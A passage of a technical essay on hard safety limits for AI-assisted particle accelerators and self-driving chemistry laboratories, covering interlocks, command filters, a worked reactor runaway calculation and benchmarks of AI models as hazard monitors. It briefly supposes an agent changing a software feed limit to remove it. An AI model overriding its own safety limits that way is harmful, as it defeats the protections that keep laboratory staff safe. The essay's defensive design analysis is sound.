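No model can train on every combination of settings, and equipment ages in ways that nobody measures. Rajput, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* that few machine-learning systems for accelerators have reached operation and even fewer have stayed in use, mainly because of such drift. In the 2025 conference paper *Towards Continual Machine Learning for Particle Accelerators*, Rajput and colleagues retrained a model through 14 successive combinations of settings. Retrained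 only on new data, the model forgot earlier settings, and its errors grew after the fifth combination. Mixing in stored samples from earlier settings kept the errors stable. They measured how well the model reproduced normal pulses but not yet how well it predicted bad ones.

Work on the predictor continued, and *Machine learning at the Spallation Neutron Source accelerator and target* (Kasparian, Rajput and colleagues, 2025) describes adding data on the beam's phase, which is sensitive to faults in the accelerating cavities. *Outlook for AI/ML tools for SNS* (Ruisard and Zhukov, July 2026) still describes the laboratory's use of machine learning for beam control and equipment health as ongoing.

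The laboratory's first operational gain from machine learning came from making trips less disruptive. *Machine Learning for Improved SNS Accelerator Health and Reliability* (Schram, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model of the neutron source's cooling system yielded better settings for its existing controllers, and the system then settled ten times faster after a disturbance. The model had no part in live control, so drift could not cause it to issue a wrong command.

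### Why a predictor should not veto a stop

Where false trips are expensive, a laboratory might be tempted to stop the beam only when the interlock and the predictor agree. Suppose the interlock misses one demand in 1,000 and the predictor misses half, independently of each other. The probability of missing a demand is then

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 if either can stop the beam,

1 − 0.999 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5 if both must agree.

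When a predictor can only add stops, its mistakes usually waste only beam time, though on a tokamak it should request a controlled ramp-down instead of an abrupt stop. A predictor that helps in this role would disable the interlock half the time if it could veto the interlock's stops.

A predictor that can only add stops does little to catch dangerous conditions the interlock misses, because it learns mostly from the interlock's own records. At PSI, a sample counted as stable if it was at least ten minutes from any trip. A dangerous condition that no sensor detected would therefore have entered the training data as normal operation. The result on unfamiliar faults at the Spallation Neutron Source suggests that a predictor can sometimes recognise faults it wasn't trained on, but those faults had also triggered the existing monitor.

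Automated tuning also makes the predictor less reliable, because an optimiser constantly tries combinations of settings that are missing from the training data. The predictor is then likely to miss more faults and raise more false alarms while the number of demands on the interlocks is also rising. A laboratory should therefore choose its interlock thresholds and test intervals as if the predictor were absent.

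## Which hazards in self-driving laboratories can have a hard limit

An interlock needs a sensor that can detect the danger and an action that ends it. Accelerators have both for most of their hazards, because escaping beam produces detectable radiation and a dump removes the beam. A chemistry or materials laboratory may have neither, so before setting any thresholds, the people who automate it have to work out which hazards an interlock could stop.

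In a self-driving laboratory, automated equipment runs experiments and software uses each result to choose the next one. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, use the term only for laboratories that can complete at least one such cycle alone and need people only when something unusual happens. One of their examples is a robot that moved around a laboratory, operated the equipment and performed 688 experiments in eight days.

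### Many hazards and no beam dump

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixes powders, bakes them in furnaces and scans the products with X-rays, often overnight and unattended. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the lab stops work and alerts a sleeping graduate student, who can log in remotely and look through the cameras (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

Halting is a reasonable safe state for powder in a crucible, but not for a reaction that makes its own heat, because the reaction continues after the pumps and robots stop. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024) add in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* that somebody may bump into a robot arm that stops while holding a volatile substance. The safe state for the LHC's beam is always an empty ring, whereas in a chemistry laboratory it depends on what the equipment was doing when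 the fault occurred.

The equipment also changes more often. Wattoo and colleagues describe these laboratories as permanently in a prototyping stage. Many instruments are custom-made, and some were not designed for automation. At the A-Lab, staff once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so the robots could start it. CERN could correct its beam loss thresholds over years of running the same machine, but a chemistry group may rearrange its bench before it has learned whether its limits were right.

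People often work close to the robots, whereas nobody may enter the LHC tunnel while beam is circulating. Laboratories also have no single quantity they can monitor to detect most faults, as the LHC monitors radiation to detect beam loss. *PREVENT* (2025) notes that the laser scanners and force sensors on mobile robots do not detect small obstacles such as vials, contaminated gloves or spilled chemicals. A robot can also drop a vial and carry on without detecting the loss.

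### Sorting the hazards

To decide where a limit belongs, it helps to ask whether the laboratory can measure the danger, how fast the danger develops, whether there is a safe state, and whether the harm is reversible.

If a sensor can detect the danger in time and the equipment has a safe state, an interlock can enforce the limit. If the danger develops too fast for an interlock to respond, or there is no safe state once the danger has begun, the limit has to be in place beforehand, preferably in the physical construction. If no sensor measures the danger, the laboratory can only control what goes into the experiment, through a command filter or a person's check. Where the harm is reversible, as with a low yield, an optimiser can safely learn from its mistakes.

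| Hazard | Measurable? | Speed | Safe state | Reversible? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess pressure | Yes, with a gauge | Milliseconds to minutes | Vented vessel | Not if the vessel bursts | Relief device; interlock on the pump or heater |
| Excess temperature | Yes, where there is a sensor | Milliseconds to hours | Heater off, unless the reaction makes its own heat | Sometimes | Separate cut-out; limit on the amount of reactant |
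| Robot collision | Partly, from force and position | Fractions of a second | Arm stopped, unless its load is dangerous | Yes for a vial, perhaps not for a person | Barriers and force limits for people; command filter for equipment |
| Fire | Yes, once it has started | Seconds to minutes | Power and fuel cut off, people out | Rarely | Little fuel; power cut-off; detectors |
| Wrong reagent | Rarely | Immediate | None after mixing | Often, at the cost of a sample | Check of bottles and their positions |
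| Incompatible mixture | Not until it reacts | Seconds to hours | Usually none after mixing | Often not | Separate storage and supply lines; command filter |

### Pressure, heat and fire

Pressure is the easiest of these hazards to give a hard limit. A rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure, needs no electronics, power or software. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety design for self-driving laboratories, recommends such devices as the last layer of protection, sized for any credible excess pressure. The LHC's relief valves were too small in 2008 because the designers had underestimated the worst credible release. A laboratory that lets an AI system choose new reactions has even less basis for estimating the worst case.

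Temperature is as easy to measure as pressure, but switching off the heater is not always effective or even possible. On 24 June 2014, a hotplate at Oak Ridge National Laboratory apparently switched itself on while unattended and started a fire in a fume hood. Six people had to leave, but nobody was hurt. Flow Sciences' *Fume hood fires* gives the official lesson as unplugging equipment that is not in use, but also raises another possible cause. If the hotplate did start by itself, a temperature limit in the control software could not have prevented the fire, because the software had not turned it on. A separate thermostat that cuts the mains supply could have prevented it.

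Some heating is too fast for a thermostat to control. *Safe-SDL* mentions flash Joule heating, in which an electric pulse heats a material to above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For such equipment, it recommends limiting the total energy available, the same approach as using a weak test beam in an accelerator.

A fire detector is an interlock that acts after the harm has started, so the amount of fuel matters as much as the speed of detection. University of Aberdeen's *Extracts from the article in Nature Chemistry July 2023* describes a laboratory fire that did not spread to the chemicals. It credits vented storage cabinets, a rule against storing self-igniting chemicals in the laboratory, and the small amount of chemical waste present, none of which depended on detecting the fire.

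Most of these accidents happened in conventional laboratories. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Incidents and Lessons Learned* likewise lists a hotplate malfunction, a pressure vessel failure and a molten salt bath explosion. For self-driving laboratories, *Safe-SDL* lists overheated reactions, robot collisions and mistaken materials, but gives no dates, places or numbers. The record is too sparse to show whether automation makes laboratory accidents more or less frequent.

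### Robot collisions and the Hein Lab's rules

The best-documented incidents with laboratory robots are minor. The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia automates organic chemistry with equipment that includes a robot arm and a device that weighs out powder behind a glass door. The door has broken more than once because a programmer forgot to include the command to open it before the arm moved in.

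The arm's own limits could not prevent this. They can stop it from hitting the floor, but they don't cover another device's door or a second arm. Wattoo and colleagues built RABIT, a command filter with eleven general rules and four specific to the Hein Lab. It records each device's state, such as whether a door is open or the arm is holding something, and checks each command against the rules and that record. If the command breaks a rule, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. Otherwise it forwards the command, reads the devices' actual states afterwards, and stops if they differ from the expected states.

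To test RABIT, a colleague played the part of an inexperienced programmer and introduced 16 dangerous mistakes into experiment scripts. The tests used cheaper robot arms and mock-up instruments. RABIT caught 8 of the mistakes. After the group improved it, it caught 12, and adding a simulator that checked the arm's path brought the total to 13. It raised no false alarms.

The first result is the fairest estimate, because the group then used the same mistakes to improve RABIT and to retest it. RABIT caught 8 of only 16 mistakes in that first test, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their figures as the rate to expect in practice. The improved version caught all six mistakes that could have broken expensive equipment.

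The failures show that a rule cannot check a condition that no sensor measures. In one test, the arm never picked up its vial, and the experiment continued without it because nothing measured whether the gripper was full. In another, RABIT checked the position of the arm but not of the vial hanging below it, and the vial hit the platform. The group fixed this by adding the vial to the arm's dimensions.

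Two arms also collided. RABIT could not compare their positions, because converting both to one coordinate system left an average error of 3 cm. Wattoo and colleagues stopped trying to predict such collisions and used fixed rules instead, which either let only one arm move at a time or divide the bench between the arms with a virtual wall. A physical wall would make the second rule a hard limit.

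RABIT does not account for people. For shared spaces, *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends monitoring a robot's speed and its distance from people, limiting the force of any contact, and testing that the stop function works. Collision with a person is one of the few laboratory hazards to which accelerator practice applies almost unchanged. The laboratory can fence off a fast robot and cut power to its motors when somebody opens the gate.

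### Wrong reagents and incompatible mixtures

Two clear liquids look the same to a camera, and control software usually identifies a bottle's contents only from what somebody entered. If that entry is wrong, every later check is based on the wrong chemical.

One solution is to have a person check the vials before the automation starts. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected a language-model agent to a robot for flow chemistry, in which reagents react while moving through narrow tubes. The agent sets up and supervises a Bayesian optimisation. A separate program with fixed rules checks each request against the robot's current state and capabilities, and allows only one series of experiments at a time. It blocks all chemistry until a technician logged in on site has certified the positions of the vials.

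The agent raised the reaction's yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. This shows that the rules left it enough freedom to be useful, but it doesn't show how many errors they would catch. It is still more realistic to ask someone for one careful check at the start than to have them approve every transfer.

Software can check each mixture against a table of incompatible substances before the robot makes it. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a simulated check that rejects hazardous combinations of reagents, overfilled containers and movements that would cause a collision. Such a table covers only the combinations that somebody has listed, and a search for new chemistry will soon include combinations that aren't in it. The hard limit is to keep one of the two incompatible substances out of the robot's reach, just as the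 trapped-ion group at Duke gave its agent no connection to the oven.

Sometimes the wrong reagent comes from the experiment itself. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish them, so the system treated the step as a success, continued to the next reaction and ended with a useless mixture. Staff then added nuclear magnetic resonance, which distinguishes molecules by their structure. The only loss was scientific, but the wrong compound could have been dangerous in a different reaction.

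Other hazards depend on facts that no instrument reports. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) gives the example of a centrifuge, where the risk to people nearby depends on whether the rotor is sealed and what is spinning inside it. The centrifuge's software interface typically reports neither. A speed limit would be easy to enforce but would not address the main danger.

### An optimiser feeding a reactor

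Suppose an optimiser tries to improve the yield of a reaction that releases 100 kJ of heat per mole. One reactant is in a stirred vessel, and a pump adds the other. The optimiser chooses how fast to add it and at what temperature to hold the vessel. Warming one litre of the mixture by one kelvin takes 2 kJ. Above 130 °C the mixture begins to decompose, which releases gas and more heat.

If the cooling fails, all the reactant that has entered the vessel but not yet reacted will go on to react and heat the mixture. With c moles per litre unreacted and no heat escaping, the temperature rises by

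ΔT = c × 100 ÷ 2 = 50c kelvin.

Each mole per litre of unreacted feed can heat the mixture by 50 °C. From 60 °C, 1 mole per litre can take it to 110 °C, and 2 moles per litre can take it to 160 °C, well past the start of decomposition. The limit on unreacted feed is (130 − 60) ÷ 50 = 1.4 moles per litre.

How much remains unreacted depends on a race between the pump and the reaction. If the pump adds F moles per litre per hour and a fraction k of the unreacted feed reacts per hour, then after a time t

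c = (F/k)(1 − e^(−kt)).

Suppose k is 4 per hour at 60 °C and halves with every 10 °C drop in temperature, so it is 1 per hour at 40 °C. The table shows what happens if the cooling fails just after the pump has added 2 moles per litre, ignoring the small change in volume.

| Vessel temperature | Feeding time | Unreacted feed | Highest temperature after cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 1 hour | 0.49 mol/L | 85 °C |
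| 40 °C | 1 hour | 1.26 mol/L | 103 °C |
| 60 °C | 10 minutes | 1.46 mol/L | 133 °C |
| 40 °C | 10 minutes | 1.84 mol/L | 132 °C |

With an hour's feed, running the reaction 20 degrees cooler makes the worst case 18 degrees hotter, because the reaction slows down and more feed accumulates. An optimiser might lower the temperature to suppress side reactions, and the change would look cautious.

An optimiser could not learn this limit from the thermometer. While the cooling works, the thermometer reads 40 or 60 °C in every row, however much unreacted feed is in the vessel. Safe Bayesian optimisation with a constraint on measured temperature would therefore classify all four settings as safe. To calculate how much feed had reacted, it would need another measurement, such as the heat carried away by the cooling water.

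A temperature trip also leaves less time to act than it seems. Suppose 2 moles per litre are unreacted at 60 °C when the cooling fails, and the rate constant k doubles with every 10 degrees of warming. The mixture would reach 75 °C after about a minute and a half and 130 °C a minute later. A trip at 75 °C that only stopped the pump would not help, because the dangerous amount would already be in the vessel. To help, the trip would have to add cold solvent or drain the mixture into a larger, cold vessel.

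The most reliable limit is therefore on the amount fed. If the pump draws from a syringe that holds only enough for 1 mole per litre, this reaction cannot heat the mixture above 110 °C, at any feed rate and any temperature the optimiser chooses between 40 and 60 °C. If the recipe needs 2 moles per litre, the laboratory can load a second syringe after a measurement confirms that the first portion has reacted. The 20-degree margin is necessary because decomposition usually begins slowly below its nominal starting temperature.

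This limit still depends on the concentration of the solution in the syringe. If somebody fills the syringe with a solution twice as strong as intended, the vessel can again receive 2 moles per litre.

### Counting the layers

Chemical engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether a process has enough protection. They start with the frequency of a fault that could cause an accident and multiply it by the probability that each layer fails to stop it:

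accidents per year = faults per year × P₁ × P₂ × P₃.

A protection layer counts only if it could prevent the accident by itself and does not depend on the fault or on another layer. Applying the analysis to the reactor shows where each limit fits among the layers.

| Quantity or event | Where the limit belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | Optimiser | A bad trial wastes only time and material |
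| Feed rate and temperature | Command filter that checks the two together | Each can be within range while the combination is dangerous |
| Total feed | Syringe size | Nothing measures the unreacted feed directly |
| Loss of cooling | Flow switch that cuts power to the pump | Stops more feed from accumulating |
| High temperature | Separate thermometer that triggers emergency cooling | Acts whatever caused the heating |
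| High pressure | Rupture disc leading to a catch tank | Works without power, but only up to its designed flow |

Suppose the cooling fails once in ten years, always at the worst moment. Somebody has fitted the wrong syringe or filled it with too strong a solution in one run out of 100. The emergency cooling fails one time in ten, at the weak end of the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508, and the rupture disc fails one time in 100. The vessel would then burst

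0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ times a year.

The optimiser's own constraints don't count as protection in this calculation, because the optimiser chose the dangerous setting. The flow switch doesn't count either, because in this scenario the feed is already in the vessel when the cooling stops.

These figures are illustrative, and the estimate depends heavily on the layers of protection failing independently. Suppose the cooling stopped because the controller's thermometer had stuck at 60 °C. If the emergency cooling used the same thermometer, it would not respond, and the estimate would rise tenfold. If the feed limit were a number in the pump's software instead of the size of a syringe, an agent that could change the number could remove the limit, and the estimate would rise a hundredfold.

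Automation can also raise the first number. A cooling pump that runs day and night will probably fail more often per year than one that runs only in working hours, and nobody may be in the room to notice. If the optimiser itself creates dangerous conditions every week, multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer, as it does for any interlock with frequent demands.

### Simulating the reaction first

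*Safe-SDL* adds a check before the reaction starts. The AI system submits a request, and the safety software reserves the equipment so that no other program can use it. The software then simulates the whole operation, including the transition, and tests the result against the laboratory's limits. It sends the commands only after this test. During the operation, control barrier functions correct any command that would take the equipment outside its safe limits. Afterwards, the software confirms that the equipment reached the expected state.

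In the paper's main example, an AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, so the software rejects the proposal. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts.

*Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but does not name the reaction or say where it took place, and it leaves new deployment results to a later version. The example therefore explains the design without showing how often it works. Adding a catalyst slowly also differs from adding a reactant slowly, because if all the reactants are already in the vessel, slow addition of the catalyst limits how fast they react but not how much heat they can release if the cooling fails halfway through.

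Simulations are also least reliable for new reactions, which are often the reason for building the laboratory. *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions about heat release until somebody has measured it. A laboratory could measure the heat from a few millilitres before allowing an optimiser to use a litre.

### AI models as safety monitors

AI models that interpret images might recognise dangers that have no dedicated sensor, such as an open bottle near a hotplate. *LABSHIELD*, a benchmark by Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), tests this with 164 laboratory tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. A robot photographed each scene from its head, torso and wrists. The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions. They also listed the hazards in their own words, rated their severity, and planned a safe course of action or refused the task.

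| | Multiple choice | Open answers | Serious hazards underrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 28.6% |

On average, the models scored 32 percentage points lower on the open answers than on multiple choice. Some drop is expected because the two scores measure different things, but people's scores fell by fewer than five points. The human advantage may be somewhat inflated, because human annotators also wrote the reference answers. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had the same multiple-choice score but differed by almost ten points on the open answers, so a written safety test would be a poor way to choose a model for this work.

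The models paid most attention to opaque, high-contrast objects and tended to overlook transparent glassware, a weakness specific to laboratories. Higher-resolution images helped. Stronger models have since replaced those in the table, so the gap may be smaller now. But even the people underrated about one in 18 serious hazards. That error rate is acceptable for an extra warning but too high for the only barrier against an explosion.

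Chemist Eye, a monitoring system at the University of Liverpool, goes further by letting such models direct robots. In *Chemist Eye* (2025), Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues placed cameras around a laboratory with three mobile robots. If a person is not wearing a lab coat, the system freezes the robots and plays a spoken warning. The robots' lithium batteries could make a fire worse, so if an infrared camera measures more than a set temperature (55 °C in the tests), the system queries a model about where the robots should go.

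The group tested the system in simulation with recordings from the laboratory. The journal version of *Chemist Eye* (2026) reports that the system recognised 88% of hazards and made 95% of decisions correctly. In the 2025 version, the 95% figure came from tests in which ordinary software first removed every position near the danger from the model's list of choices. When one model had the full list and a flat map of the laboratory, it chose well in only one of ten simulated fires, and its most common mistake was to leave a robot too close to the fire. With the shortened list, it chose well in nine of ten.

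Most of the safety therefore came from a fixed rule about distance, and the model chose among positions that were already acceptable. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the models are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions alone but are promising for alerting people. The most accurate way of asking a model whether somebody had collapsed took almost 7 seconds, which is fast enough to call for help but too slow to stop a robot arm.

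### Limits in device drivers

Each laboratory currently has to write many of these limits itself. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. Each device gets a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "read temperature" or "set temperature" into the device's own language. The driver also produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits will be enforced.

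Stating the limits in a standard form should make them easier to check and reuse. It also gives an agent information that is not in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. But a limit enforced in a driver is a command filter, so it cannot stop a hotplate that switches itself on. A driver could enforce the reactor's permitted feed rate, but the reactor would still need the physical limits provided by the syringe and rupture disc.

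The limits may also be wrong. Users can describe their equipment in ordinary language, either directly or by answering an agent's questions. An agent could misunderstand an answer and record a limit that later agents will treat as authoritative. A person should check each limit against the manufacturer's manual, and the device should still enforce its own limits.

Early users report gains in speed and reliability. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one kind of drug-dose experiment about three times faster, and an agent at the quantum computing company QuEra wrote a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency without help 99.3% of the time. Anthropic is still developing safety evaluations with its partners.

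Limits on commands do not address the problem of an agent misdiagnosing a physical fault. At the biotechnology company Genentech, protein samples foamed and caused errors, which the agent, Claude, treated as software bugs. Researchers had to guide it to recognise that the fault was physical and needed a physical correction. The mistake affected only an assay. If a blocked tube had caused the error, an agent that kept rewriting the code and restarting the pump could have raised the pressure each time, with every command inside its limits. A pressure interlock would stop the pump without diagnosing the fault, and a rule could require a person to inspect the equipment before restarting it.

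### Can a small laboratory afford this?

CERN has protection experts, review panels and a network of interlocks, while a chemistry group may have a few students and a bench setup that changes every month. If the group copied accelerator practice, the safeguards could cost more than the equipment they protect and slow down the research that justified the automation.

The evidence gives this objection some support. One researcher at the Hein Lab needed about three hours to describe the equipment to RABIT, and its developers spent another four finding mistakes in the description, including a wrong minus sign. The researcher could not have completed the description alone. Checking each movement in the simulator added about 2 seconds per command, which more than doubled the running time, though the basic rules added only 0.03 seconds. The Berlinguette Lab, at the same university, had abandoned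 its safety sensors because they malfunctioned and could raise frequent false alarms.

But only a few hazards need this much effort. If a robot breaks a vial, the laboratory loses a sample, so a command filter or even trial and error is enough. Grading hazards by frequency and harm, as CERN did, lets a small group focus on the few that could injure somebody or start a fire. Hard limits for these hazards are often cheap. A smaller syringe costs nothing extra, and a separate thermostat or a pressure relief valve needs no software.

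Accidents are also expensive. In December 2008, a syringe came apart in the hands of a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the chemical inside, which ignites in air, set her clothes on fire. She died of her burns 18 days later. *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) puts the cost to the university system at more than $24.5 million. That case was extreme and involved no automation. After the more ordinary fire in the Aberdeen extracts, eleven staff spent about 1,000 hours restoring the laboratories, at an uninsured cost of €50,000. A €500 cut-out would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a fire by one percentage point over its lifetime, even without counting injuries or lost research.

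Laboratories can also share the work. All eleven of RABIT's general rules could apply in other laboratories, and its developers found that they could describe most of the Berlinguette Lab's equipment in the same terms. Standard drivers could make this work easier to share. Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues (2024) report in *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* that participants wanted common interfaces for equipment, several tiers of safety, automatic shutdown when something abnormal happens, and human oversight of critical decisions.

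Frequent changes are the hardest part of the objection to answer, because a new instrument can invalidate old rules. A laboratory can reduce the problem by putting its hard limits around the bench instead of on each instrument. A ventilated enclosure with an interlocked door, a main power cut-off and a cap on the quantity of flammable solvent can stay the same while the equipment inside changes. Staff would have to review these limits only when an experiment brought in a hazard the limits were not designed for, such as a toxic gas or a larger reactor. The enclosure would protect people better than instruments, because a robot could still break the equipment inside it.
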